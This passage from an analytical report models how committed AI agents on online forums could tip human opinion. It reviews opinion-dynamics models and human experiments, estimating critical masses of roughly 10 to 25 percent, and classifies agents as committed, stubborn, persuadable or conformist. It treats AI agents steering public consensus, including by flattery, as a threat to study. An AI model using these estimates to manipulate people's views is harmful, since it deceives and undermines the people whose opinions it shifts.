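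Adding agents can win over fewer people, as a small example shows. Most of a forum is at 0.1, one person is at 0.5, another is at 0.7, and the agents are at 0.9, with $\varepsilon$ still 0.2. If there is one agent, the person at 0.7 averages 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and stays there for a round, while the person at 0.5 moves to 0.6. A few rounds later both are within range of the agent, and both end up at 0.9. If there are ten agents, the person at 0.7 moves to 0.85 in the first round. The other person moves to 0.6, where no one else is within range, and stays there. The majority at 0.1 ignores the agents in both cases.

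Bounded confidence is only partly a smooth model. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) concedes that he and Krause had wrongly suggested smooth transitions as the confidence bound $\varepsilon$ grows, and calls the actual transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". The exact pattern in the 2014 simulations deserves little weight because Hegselmann ran each setting only once, starting from perfectly evenly spaced opinions.

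It is also uncertain how far people follow the rule. In support of it, Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment on wealth redistribution in which people converged more with peers they felt close to. But in an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, how two people responded to each other depended on the difference in their confidence, not the distance between their opinions.

### When these models suit people

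The averaging and copying rules have no critical mass because people respond in proportion to what they encounter. Twice as many contacts at A move a person twice as far, or make a switch twice as likely. To test this for yes-or-no positions, researchers estimate the exponent $\alpha$ in

$$\text{probability of switching to A} \propto (\text{share of contacts at A})^{\alpha}$$

The voter model has $\alpha = 1$. If the two sides are otherwise equal, a person at B with 10% of contacts at A switches to A with probability 10%. With $\alpha = 2$ the probability is only 1%, so a small minority has little effect until it grows, which makes tipping possible. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the probability is 32%, so small minorities are very persuasive, including the last people at B. Starnini and colleagues report a theoretical result that in this case no number of agents committed to A can bring about a consensus.

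Experiments have not established a single value for the exponent. According to Starnini and colleagues, experiments that support an exponent below 1 typically involve people without strong prior opinions, while those that test for an exponent above 1 involve people who already hold a view that their peers contradict. One statistical analysis estimated an exponent above 1, but the estimate was barely distinguishable from 1. The difference between the two kinds of experiment suggests that smooth change is more likely on a new local question than on one where people have already taken sides, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

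There is also some evidence on opinions that lie along a scale, such as how much the town should spend on cycling. When Chacoma and Zanette let people revise such opinions, people most often kept their original opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other person's. This is a mixture of commitment, averaging and copying, so a smooth model seems a reasonable first guess for such questions.

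Rewards for matching other people tend to produce thresholds instead, because people do better by ignoring A while few partners use it. The smooth models are therefore a better starting point for opinions than for conventions, but some behaviour without an explicit reward also has thresholds. In a field experiment on Twitter that Starnini and colleagues describe, researchers used bots to control how many sources exposed users to a hashtag. A threshold model explained adoption better than a model in which each exposure had an independent chance of leading to adoption.

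## Models with a tipping point

Under the averaging and copying rules, people respond to a position in proportion to how much of it they encounter. A critical mass can appear when people instead respond less than proportionally to small minorities and more than proportionally to large majorities.

Suppose the people in the cycle-lane forum follow Wyse and Foxall's memory rule and express the majority view among the last three positions they heard. If 10% of the positions people hear support the lane, only 2.8% of people will have heard support at least twice in three and will express it themselves. If 90% of the positions support the lane, 97.2% of people will express support. The rule makes rare views rarer, which protects an existing consensus against a few committed agents. It also makes common views more common, which completes the change once the consensus starts to fail.

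### The response function

Wyse and Foxall turned this idea into a general condition. They used a mean-field model, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, so that only the share of each position matters. Let $r$ be the share of A in what people hear. The opinion response function $\Phi(r)$ gives the share of uncommitted people who say A after hearing that mix for a while. If a share $p$ of the network is committed to A, then A makes up $p + (1-p)\Phi(r)$ of everything that people and agents say. What people hear is what others say, so opinion is in balance when

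$$r = p + (1-p)\,\Phi(r)$$

Under the copying rule $\Phi(r) = r$, and the only solution for any $p$ above zero is $r = 1$. Everyone ends up at A, as in the smooth models. With a memory of three, $\Phi(r) = 3r^2 - 2r^3$. Here $r = 1$ is still a solution, but any others must satisfy

$$r - 2r^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 10% committed, the other solutions are $r = 1/6$ and $r = 1/3$. The lower one is stable. About 7% of the uncommitted people hold A at any time, and if a few more adopt it by chance, their number soon falls back. The higher one is a tipping point, so if some event pushes A well above a third of what people hear, A spreads to everyone.

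The left side of the equation is never larger than 1/8, which it reaches at $r = 1/4$. If $p$ exceeds 1/9, the right side is larger than 1/8, and only $r = 1$ remains. The critical mass is therefore 11.1%. As $p$ rises to this value, the stable state and the watershed move towards each other, meet and disappear, which mathematicians call a fold. With 5% committed, 1% of the other people hold A in the long run. This share rises to 7% with 10% committed, 13% with 11%, and 100% with 12%.

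Wyse and Foxall proved that the same thing happens for any response function that starts at zero, reaches one half when $r$ is one half, and gets steadily steeper in between. If the curve then flattens out in a mirror image, forming an S shape, there is one critical mass, which is always below 50%.

The change is also hard to reverse. If the agents leave after everyone has moved to A, people hear only A and stay with it, as they do under DeGroot's rule.

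The equation depends on what people hear, so $p$ can stand for the agents' share of the messages people hear (their effective share) rather than their share of accounts. Agents that post a lot can therefore pass the critical mass with fewer than 11.1% of the accounts.

### The binary agreement model

The most famous critical mass, about 10%, comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). The paper uses the binary agreement model, a version of the naming game, which researchers had devised to explain how a population settles on a shared word. Each person in the model holds position A, position B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices a position to a random listener, and a speaker who holds both picks one at random. If the listener already holds that position, speaker and listener keep only that one. If not, the listener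 now holds both.

A person who holds B and hears A once therefore becomes undecided, and must hear A again to drop B. Before that, they can easily return to B, either by hearing B or by saying it to someone who holds it. As a result, opinion shifts less than in proportion to the size of a small minority.

Let $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{AB}$ be the shares of the network that are uncommitted and hold A, B or both. In a very large network they change as follows:

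$$\frac{dn_A}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}\,n_A + \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,n_{AB}$$

$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}\,n_B - p\,n_B$$

The first term covers conversations between someone at A and someone at B, which leave the listener undecided. The second covers conversations between two undecided people, who settle on whichever position the speaker voices. The third is each side's net gain from talking to undecided people. Committed agents appear only in the last terms. They make people at B undecided at the rate $p\,n_B$ and win over undecided people at the rate $\tfrac{3}{2}p\,n_{AB}$. The extra half comes from undecided people who happen to say A to an agent and settle on it.

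Setting both rates to zero gives a critical mass of 9.79%. With 5% committed, about 93% of the other people hold only B, 6% hold both and 1% hold only A. Just below the critical mass, these figures are 72%, 17% and 11%. Just above it, everyone ends up holding only A.

In a finite network, chance eventually produces a consensus on A even below the critical mass, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the population $N$. Xie and colleagues measured time in rounds in which each person speaks once on average. Below the critical mass, the number of rounds grows roughly as $e^{\alpha N}$, where $\alpha$ shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches the critical value. If one network takes 1,000 rounds to reach consensus, a network twice as large with the same $p$ takes about a million. Above the critical mass, the time grows only as the logarithm of $N$, so doubling the population adds a fixed number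 of rounds.

A critical mass is therefore a sharp threshold only in large groups. In a work group of 20 people, a minority smaller than the predicted critical mass may still win by chance within a reasonable time. Wyse and Foxall saw the same effect in their simulations, where small populations tipped even when the minority was below the predicted share.

The 10% figure has become something of a rule of thumb, but it depends on the details of the rule. Suppose only the listener changes after a conversation, so that undecided speakers no longer return to B by saying B to someone who holds it. The critical mass then falls to 7.2%. (Wyse and Foxall analysed this case as a variant of their memory model.)

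The historical support is also thin. Xie and colleagues note that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. But that 10% includes people who were not committed campaigners, and African Americans had made up more than 10% for most of the country's earlier history. Xie and colleagues recommend the model for cases where people lose little by switching and want to agree, which fits the vocabulary people use on a forum better than their politics.

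### Majority rule in small groups

People often discuss things in groups instead of pairs. Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, sorted a population into random groups of three. Everyone except the committed agents adopts the majority position of their group, and then the groups reshuffle. Let $q_t$ be the share of the whole population at A, including the committed share $p$. Their equation can take this form:

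$$q_{t+1} = p + (q_t - p)\left[1 - (1-q_t)^2\right] + (1-q_t)\,q_t^2$$

The committed agents stay at A. Uncommitted people at A switch to B only if both of their partners are at B, and people at B switch to A only if both of their partners are at A. Without committed agents, whichever position starts with a majority wins. With 15% committed, support for A settles at 20% if it starts below 37.5%, and A takes over if it starts above that threshold. As the committed share $p$ rises, the stable level and the threshold move closer together, and they merge when $p$ reaches $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 17.2%.

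Both this model and the memory model use a majority of three, but the critical mass is 17.2% here and 11.1% in the memory model. They differ because a person's own current position counts as one of the three votes in Galam and Jacobs's groups. To switch to A, someone at B must meet two people at A at once, while in the memory model two of the last three encounters are enough.

Change can be slow just above the critical mass. With 20% committed and nobody else at A initially, A gains one to three percentage points a round early on. It takes 15 rounds to reach a majority, then only six more to reach nearly everyone. A moderator who watched this forum for a few weeks might reasonably conclude that the agents were having a modest, gradual effect, even though the old consensus was already unstable.

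A shared leaning can matter in these models even if nobody is committed. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes discussions in groups of even size, which can end in a tie. If a shared prejudice settles every tie in favour of position A, the tipping point for A drops below 50%. In groups of four it drops to about 23%, so A wins even if only a quarter of the population supports it at first. A shared AI prior could have the same effect if evenly split groups let an assistant decide.

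### Longer memories

People who remember more of what they have heard are harder to tip. In Wyse and Foxall's model, there is no critical mass with a memory of one or two, as long as people with one A and one B in memory say each equally often. The critical mass rises from 11.1% with a memory of three to 31% with a memory of 25. In a simulation of 10,000 people with a memory of 25, the old convention survived a committed share of 30.8% and collapsed at 31%.

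As memory grows without limit, the critical mass approaches 50%, because people who remember hundreds of encounters rarely mistake a minority for a majority.

A memory length of 12 gives a critical mass of about 24%, close to the 25% that was enough to tip conventions in laboratory groups of people. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence for the model, since adjusting the memory length can produce any critical mass from 11% to nearly 50%.

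### Committed people on the other side

In a real forum, B will probably have some supporters who never give it up. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, added such a group to the binary agreement model and mapped the outcomes on a diagram whose axes are the shares committed to A and to B.

When both committed shares are small, the network has two stable states, one mostly at A and one mostly at B, and it stays near the one where it started. On the diagram, this region is shaped like a beak whose two edges are lines of folds. Crossing one edge eliminates the state that is mostly at B, and crossing the other eliminates the state that is mostly at A. The edges meet at a point called a cusp, where each committed share is 16.2%. If either share is larger than that, the network has only one stable state, and the balance of opinion shifts gradually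 as the committed groups grow.

Solving their equations shows how many agents it takes to overturn a consensus on B:

| Committed to B | Committed to A needed to tip | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | 11.1% | 6.1 points |
| 10% | 12.9% | 2.9 points |
| 15% | 15.3% | 0.3 points |

Committed defenders thus give surprisingly little protection. If 5% of the forum would never abandon B, the share of agents needed to tip it rises by only 1.3 percentage points. Galam and Jacobs found the same pattern in groups of three. When 15% are committed to B, the critical mass rises from 17.2% to about 20.5%, and tipping disappears once each side has 25% committed to it.

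Xie and colleagues also simulated a network of 200 people who each had about six contacts. When 10% were committed to each side, the majority still held B after 2,500 steps, but when 12.5% were committed to A, the majority switched to A within 250 steps.

### A third position

Agents from rival companies might lean in different directions. *Divide-and-Conquer Policy in the Naming Game* (Ma, Cross and colleagues, 2024) found that groups committed to different positions can still help each other. In its model, all uncommitted people start at B, one group is committed to A, and a smaller group is committed to a third position, C.

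As the group committed to C grows from zero, the share that A needs first falls, because both groups draw people away from B. It is lowest when about 7.7% are committed to C. Beyond that point, C becomes A's main rival, and the share A needs rises as C grows. Many small groups can help or hinder A, depending on their number and how evenly the committed agents are spread among them. So running a forum's agents on several models with different priors does not necessarily make the people's original consensus safer, although it may make it harder to predict which position will replace it.

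### Agents that only lean

The models so far assume that committed agents always say A. Many AI agents have a leaning that falls short of this, such as saying A 80% of the time whatever they hear. People then hear the same mix as if four fifths of the agents were committed to A and one fifth to B. If agents say A with probability $s$, the balance equation becomes

$$r = ps + (1-p)\,\Phi(r)$$

With a memory of three, the critical mass rises from 11.1% for fully committed agents to 12.6% at $s = 0.9$, 14.6% at $s = 0.8$ and 21.9% at $s = 0.6$. A strong but imperfect leaning is nearly as effective as full commitment. These figures do not cover agents that yield when people disagree with them, because how often those agents say A depends on what the people say.

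*A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a bias that doesn't come from committed agents. Each person looks at two random contacts and adopts A only if both seem to hold it. Each time someone looks at a contact, there is a probability $p$ that they see A regardless of what the contact thinks. A feed that favours one side, or a tool that rewrites people's posts, might have this effect.

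Capannoli and colleagues proved that B disappears quickly if the bias reaches a critical value, while below it some people stay at B for a very long time. The critical value is

$$p_c = \frac{\sqrt{1-\varrho}}{1+\sqrt{1-\varrho}}$$

Here $\varrho$ is the average of 1/(number of accounts a person follows), with extra weight for people who have many followers. If everyone follows six accounts, $p_c$ is 47.7%. $p_c$ approaches 50% as people follow more accounts, and is lower if the most-followed people follow few others.

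Opinion does not jump at this transition, although Capannoli and colleagues call it sharp. If everyone follows six accounts, the share of people still at B is 78% with a bias of 30% and about 20% with a bias of 45%, and it falls steadily to zero at 47.7%. The change is gradual because of the response function. When people follow many accounts, the bias has the same effect as a committed share $p$, and $\Phi(r) = r^2$. This function is below $r$ for all $r$ between 0 and 1, so people are reluctant to adopt A even when most of what they see is A. For an abrupt change, people must not only discount minorities but also follow large majorities more than proportionally. Otherwise, a growing movement towards A never becomes self-sustaining.

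### A model of people and AI together

Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022), in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, applied similar mathematics directly to mixed networks. They adapted the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnets. Every person and AI agent holds −1 or +1, has a bias of its own, and responds to others both in pairs and in groups of three. If all members are alike, their average opinion $m$ in equilibrium satisfies

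$$m = \tanh(Km^2 + Jm + h)$$

where $h$ is the bias, $J$ the strength of influence in pairs and $K$ its strength in groups of three. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, so the equation can have several solutions, much like the balance equation for response functions. If $J$ and $h$ are zero, the average opinion stays at zero until $K$ reaches about 2.02, and then jumps.

Contucci and colleagues modeled people and AI agents with different biases and strengths of influence, and varied the share of AI agents. For some settings, a tiny increase in that share makes the average opinion jump from negative to positive, sometimes with an undecided state in between. The jump happens at a smaller AI share when AI agents influence each other strongly or when groups that contain both people and AI have more influence, and at a larger share when people influence each other strongly.

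The model is better evidence that such jumps are possible than that they are likely. Its AI agents are not committed, and differ from people only in the numbers assigned to them. The average opinion includes the agents' own opinions, so part of any shift comes simply from adding more agents. The three-way influence is also an odd description of conversation, because if $K$ is positive, two members who both hold −1 push a third towards +1.

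Contucci and colleagues acknowledge that they used no data and ignored time. Their calculation finds the state that is most probable in the very long run, but a large network can stay in its old state for an exponentially long time after another becomes more probable. The AI share at which their model jumps is therefore not a critical mass in Xie and colleagues' sense, and may be well below the share needed to change a real consensus within years.

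### The thresholds side by side

The critical masses in the table range from zero to one half, mostly because the models differ in how people respond to what they hear. The number of AI agents alone is therefore not enough to judge the argument's third premise. The values apply when everyone starts at B and, except in the row for Capannoli and colleagues, when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

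| Model | How an uncommitted person changes position | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, or a memory of one or two | In proportion to what they hear | None: any committed share wins eventually |
| Binary agreement, only the listener changes | Hears A, becomes undecided, then takes the next position heard | 7.2% |
| Binary agreement (Xie and colleagues) | The same, but speakers also settle on a position when a listener shares it | 9.8% |
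| Binary agreement with 10% committed to B | The same | 12.9% |
| Memory of three (Wyse and Foxall) | Holds the majority of the last three positions heard | 11.1% |
| Memory of three, agents say A 80% of the time | The same | 14.6% |
| Groups of three (Galam and Jacobs) | Adopts the majority of a group that includes themselves | 17.2% |
| Groups of three with 15% committed to B | The same | 20.5% |
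| Memory of 25 (Wyse and Foxall) | Holds the majority of the last 25 positions heard | 31% |
| Unlimited memory | Holds the true majority position | 50% |
| Biased perception (Capannoli and colleagues) | Adopts A only if two contacts both seem to hold it | Bias of 47.7% if everyone follows six accounts, reached gradually |
| People and AI (Contucci and colleagues) | Responds to pairs and groups of three, with random variation | No single value: depends on the strengths of influence |

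## Tipping experiments with people

Experiments can show how people respond to what they hear, but most of what we know about tipping concerns arbitrary choices such as names and colours.

### Overturning a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them among ten groups. Each group had 20 to 30 members, including confederates who secretly worked for the researchers. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. A computer paired members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Each then saw what the partner had typed, but not who the partner was or how many people were in the group. Every group soon settled on a name.

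At that point all the confederates in a group began typing the same alternative, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. This design guaranteed three of the argument's four premises: the minority shared a position, never gave it up and looked to the participants like ordinary members. Only the minority's size varied, from 15% to 35% of the group.

In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the group. A few participants tried the new name but eventually went back to the old one, and in the last round an average of 6% of participants were using it. In each of the other five groups, a majority of participants adopted the new name. By the end, between 72% and 100% had adopted it where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, and everyone had where they made up 31%.

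In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one group and succeeded in the other, which had just one more of them. But the two groups consisted of different people, so some of the difference may be luck. One person is also about four percentage points of a group of 24. When Centola and colleagues simulated groups of that size over short periods, the outcome was uncertain for any minority between 20% and 30%. The experiment is good evidence that there is a threshold somewhere around that range, but weaker evidence of exactly where.

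The more precise figure of 24.3% comes from the memory model, applied to large populations. Centola and colleagues estimated people's memory length from the names they typed in this experiment and earlier ones, not from which groups tipped. This makes the match with the results more convincing than if they had been free to pick any memory length. Lengths of 9 to 13 all fitted well and predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. In the balance equation for response functions, they correspond to critical masses of roughly 22% to 26%. (Predicting 80% of choices is less impressive than it sounds, since most people type the established name most of the time.)

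Tipping also takes time, so a short experiment can miss a change that is already under way. The trials lasted 45 rounds on average, and each person had about one meeting per round. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 people, even a minority of 50% had not won everyone over after 20 rounds. Minorities of 25% to 30% had not always done so after 45 rounds, but nearly all had after 100.

The results do not fit the binary agreement model's 10% threshold, at least for this task. Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to be universal, because it depends on people's memory and on how attached they are to the old convention.

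### Groups that want to change but don't

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) used no confederates, so any change had to start with the participants. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one and at random, their rewards switched to favour green, until the whole group would have been better off changing. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that rose with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

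Let $b$ be the extra reward for choosing green, $c$ the largest possible penalty and $q$ the share of the group at green. If the penalty grows in proportion to the share at the other colour, then choosing green costs $c(1-q)^2$ on average and choosing blue costs $cq^2$. Green pays once $b$ exceeds the difference, $c(1-2q)$, which happens when

$$q > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{b}{c}\right)$$

Andreoni and colleagues varied this threshold. At 43%, none of six groups abandoned blue. At 30% all six did, and at 23% five of six did. In another condition the students set the penalty themselves, so high that the threshold averaged 40%. Five of those six groups stayed with blue, although by the end everyone preferred green.

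These thresholds are the share of people who must already have switched before an ordinary person benefits from following. They are not critical masses of committed members, because nobody in the experiment was committed. The results are relevant to mixed networks because they show that a consensus can survive after everyone has stopped wanting it, though such a consensus is fragile. With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups changed after a poll in which members could state their preferred colour, and four of six did after learning what people in other groups preferred. If the people on a forum already privately lean towards the AI agents' position, a poll might tip them without any committed minority.

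The students who switched early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed at blue. AI agents don't lose earnings this way, so they have one less reason than people to give up.

### Very small minorities and estimates from the field

Much smaller minorities sometimes seem to be enough. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2022) extended the binary agreement model to group conversations. They simulated it on contacts recorded by wearable sensors among 327 people at a French high school. One committed person, 0.3% of the school, won over everyone else in 95% of the simulations.

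The result depends on what people do after agreeing. In the original model, people who agree on one name forget the other. In the simulations of the school, they did so only about a third of the time and otherwise remembered both, so the new name stayed in circulation even after people had agreed on the old one. When they always forgot the other name, the lone person failed to spread the new one. Iacopini and colleagues ran simulations on other contact records with 3% of people committed. When they made people slightly less likely to forget, the two names coexisted indefinitely. Very small and very large groups helped the minority more than medium-sized ones.

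Reluctance to change helps the minority here because people in the model are reluctant to discard a name but add a new one as soon as they hear it. That is plausible for slang, since a teenager can easily know two words for the same thing. It is much less plausible that an opponent of a cycle lane would hold both views after hearing one argument for it.

Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% to about 40%, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviews models, experiments and field data, and adds another definition.

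| Evidence | Share | Whom the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in English and Spanish usage, cited by Iacopini and colleagues | As low as 0.3% | A committed minority |
| Villages in Honduras, cited by Everall and colleagues | 20% to 30% | People whom an intervention targeted |
| Naming experiment (Centola and colleagues) | About 25% | Confederates |
| Cases that tipped, in models and data (Everall and colleagues) | 10% to 43% | Everyone who has adopted the new norm when adoption accelerates fastest |
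| Women in corporate leadership, cited by Centola and colleagues | 30%, or nearly 40% | Women, whatever their views |

The figures for women in leadership are hypotheses from qualitative studies, and being on a board doesn't commit a woman to a particular position. The language figure may understate what the change required, because Everall and colleagues list institutional policy among its main causes, and a spelling reform backed by an academy doesn't depend only on a few committed writers.

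Everall and colleagues found an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in experimental and observational data. These averages are close to Centola's 25% but are not quite independent support for it, because the data include Centola's and Andreoni's experiments, the averages cover only the cases that tipped, and the count of adopters includes early converts as well as committed members. Everall and colleagues also note that several models have very low thresholds that don't appear in the empirical data they analysed.

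Rates of female genital cutting across 45 Sudanese communities showed no jump between low and high, although theorists had expected a threshold. Researchers had thought that families practised cutting because other families did, which would make it a convention that could tip. Most communities should then have had either very high or very low rates.

### What the payment does

Centola and colleagues paid people to agree, which is the main obstacle to applying their naming experiment to opinions. As in any coordination game, a participant earns more by using the old name until more than half of their partners use the new one.

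So the payment at first discourages people from switching to the new name and later encourages them to. Without it, early converts would lose nothing by switching, which could lower the critical mass. But the last holdouts would also lose nothing by keeping the old name, so the change might never become self-sustaining. We can't tell from the payment alone whether changing opinions takes a larger or smaller minority than changing names, or whether opinions have a critical mass at all.

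The payment also makes it hard to know whether people have changed their minds. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, points out that they may go along with a new position only for the money. This matters a good deal for opinions, because someone who repeats a view without believing it may drop it in a secret ballot. It hardly matters in the naming game, where people choose a name for a stranger in a photograph and have no beliefs about which name is right.

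### Influence without a reward for agreeing

People conform even when they aren't paid to. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several confederates give the same obviously wrong answer. About 32% of their answers followed the confederates, and about three quarters of the participants conformed at least once, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 reassessment. Textbook accounts often neglect that the other 68% of answers were independent. *Conformity in numbers* adds that only a unanimous majority reliably produced conformity. This suggests that a few committed AI agents could quite easily help people who already have doubts to voice them, by breaking the unanimity of a forum.

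The psychologist Serge Moscovici studied the influence of minorities rather than majorities, as Asch had. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) recounts his claim that a minority can have as much influence as a majority, or even more in proportion to its size. In his best-known experiment, from 1969, groups of six people named the colour of blue slides. Two of the six were confederates who called every slide green. The other four called the slides green in about 8% of their answers, but in only about 1% when the confederates were inconsistent, so consistency mattered. Even so, the consistent minority had little effect for a third of the group, a share well above Centola's 25%. The slides were plainly blue, so the minority had a hard case to make, as an AI agent would if it argued against something people can check for themselves.

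In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize these experiments for their simple tasks, small samples and unrealistically rigid minorities. The last criticism is weaker for AI agents, which may turn out to be that rigid.

Wu and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a political discussion. They paid 456 Chinese students a flat fee of 10 yuan to answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 99, including who was mainly responsible for the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The students worked in groups of about 28. After answering, they saw the opinions of five others and could revise their own, three times in all. In each group, the researchers picked seven people, about 25%, whose first answers were similar to each other and far from the mainstream. These people were free to change their minds.

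When members saw the opinions of five random others, the minority had almost no influence on the majority and drifted towards it. The minority resisted the majority better, and pulled it slightly towards the minority view, when three of the five opinions shown to minority members at the start came from others in the minority. Public opinion did not reverse in any condition.

A share of 25% therefore does not by itself guarantee that opinion will tip. But this experiment differed from Centola's in that the students had no reward for matching, no commitment to their positions and only three chances to revise them. Any of these differences could explain why opinion didn't tip. An experiment that placed committed members in such a discussion for 50 rounds would be much more informative about AI agents.

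### Prior conviction and identity

Nobody in the naming experiment had a reason to prefer one name to another. Centola and colleagues extended their model to people who favour the old convention, and wrote that the minority would need to be only slightly larger. This seems too optimistic for strong preferences. With a memory of 12, the critical mass from the balance equation rises from 24% to about 29% if people stay with the old name whenever their memories are evenly split. It rises to about 43% if matching on the old name is worth twice as much to them as matching on the new one.

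Preferences can also work in the minority's favour. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, a minority of less than 10% is enough to tip the group if people value the new convention twice as much as the old one. There is some experimental support for the idea that behaviour spreads more easily when people prefer it. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, an experiment from 2026, seeing others break a rule strongly increased rule-breaking, while seeing others follow it had little effect. AI agents that tell people what they would rather hear could tip opinion with a much smaller share of the network than agents that ask something of them.

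A political identity can make people resist change even when their material interests stay the same. *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* reports an experiment from around the 2020 US election, in which people had incentives to coordinate their choices. Once a group had a norm, the researchers gave some members a reason to abandon it. Groups that chose between neutral labels soon moved to a new norm, and many people the intervention had not targeted also changed. Other groups had the same payoffs but chose between partisan images. They settled on their first norm faster, and the intervention had no detectable effect beyond the people it targeted. This is probably the best evidence against applying the 25% figure to politics, because only the labels differed between the groups.

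Some people also hold out even when there are no partisan labels. In *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations*, 592 people chose colours in 21 sessions, and five to seven of the sessions, depending on the setting, ended without a consensus.

### Do the results carry over to opinions?

The best argument that the results carry over is that approval can replace the payment. Someone who disagrees with a whole work group may face ridicule or lose influence, and agreeing is often pleasant. Andreoni and colleagues intended their penalty to represent such pressures, including fear of sanctions and concern for one's image. If approval depends on how many people hold each view, it creates the same incentives as the 10 cents, at first discouraging people from switching early and later discouraging them from holding out.

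Evidence from a divisive issue partly supports this. Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, asked more than 5,000 Americans what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves, with incentives to answer truthfully. Most people's support depended on how many others gave theirs, and their thresholds varied with how much pressure they felt to conform. But Everall and colleagues, who reproduce the answers from an earlier sample, emphasize how many people would support the policy, or refuse to, whatever anyone else did. A committed minority can't win over the people who would always refuse, and those people act as committed members of the other side.

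Özden argues against generalizing the results because of the arbitrary names, the payment and the one-to-one meetings. The objection to the payment is the weakest, since approval is also a reward, though a vaguer one. The objection to the names is stronger, because people have reasons for many of their opinions. Özden also cites research that found a tipping point of 50% to 65% for choosing reusable mugs over disposable cups, a choice that involves little deep conviction.

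The one-to-one meetings may matter because participants in the naming game could judge the group only by their own recent encounters. On a forum that displays the number of votes for each view, people can see which view has the majority. Seeing the count is like having a very long memory, which raises the critical mass towards one half. But if the agents can vote too, the count includes their votes and makes their side look bigger.

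The finding that a threshold exists therefore generalizes more easily than the 25% figure. That figure is a reasonable first guess for a forum's choice of words, because people want to be understood and don't much mind which term they use. On a new local question such as a cycle lane, few people have firm views and a group's influence may grow smoothly with its size, so there may be no threshold. On abortion or party politics, the experiments give little reason to expect that a committed quarter of the members could overturn a consensus among the rest.

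## Whether AI agents hold their position

The confederates in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment kept using the same name because the researchers had told them to. AI agents may have no such instructions, so a biased agent won't necessarily hold its position. Whether it does depends on the model, the question and the operator's instructions.

### Four types of agent

An agent is committed by instruction if its operator, or a program around the language model, makes it repeat a position regardless of what it reads. It is stubborn by disposition if nobody told it to keep its position but its training gave it a leaning that disagreement rarely shifts. A persuadable agent with a leaning moves towards the views of the people it talks to but still favours the view it started with. A conformist adopts whatever position most of the others hold.

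A formula from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes the last three types. It gives the probability that an agent chooses A when a share $q$ of the others hold A:

$$P(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta\,(2q - 1 + h)\big)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ is its lean towards A. The agent is equally likely to choose either position when $q = (1-h)/2$. With a lean of 0.4, that happens when 30% of the others hold A. With a lean above 1, the agent favours A even if everyone else holds B.

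The table shows how often each type of agent says A, using invented values of $\beta$ and $h$. The last column shows what share of the network would have to be agents of that type to overturn a consensus on B, if people follow the majority of the last three positions they heard.

| Type of agent | Nobody else at A | A quarter at A | Half at A | Everyone at A | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
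| Committed by instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| Stubborn by disposition ($\beta = 3$, $h = 1.3$) | 86% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 11.2% |
| Persuadable with a lean ($\beta = 1$, $h = 0.5$) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 27.8% |
| Conformist ($\beta = 3$, $h = 0$) | under 1% | 5% | 50% | over 99% | None |

Persuadable agents can also start a change, but it takes more than twice as many as with committed or stubborn agents, because persuadable agents often say B while B dominates. Conformists cannot overturn the consensus, however many there are, because they repeat it.

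Conformists still affect how many committed agents a change requires. If a fifth of the network are conformists without a lean, the critical mass of committed agents rises from 11.1% to 14.1%. If the same conformists lean 0.4 towards A, the critical mass falls to 8.0%, although they could not start the change alone. In both cases, they speed up the change once A is popular enough.

Persuadable agents do better if people average what they hear. Suppose agents make up 5% of a forum, and each round they give 20% weight to their shared prior and 80% to the forum's average opinion. The forum then moves towards the prior as fast as it would with 1% committed agents. Because the agents always pull in the same direction, people with no attachment to their first view eventually reach the prior.

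### How well instructions work

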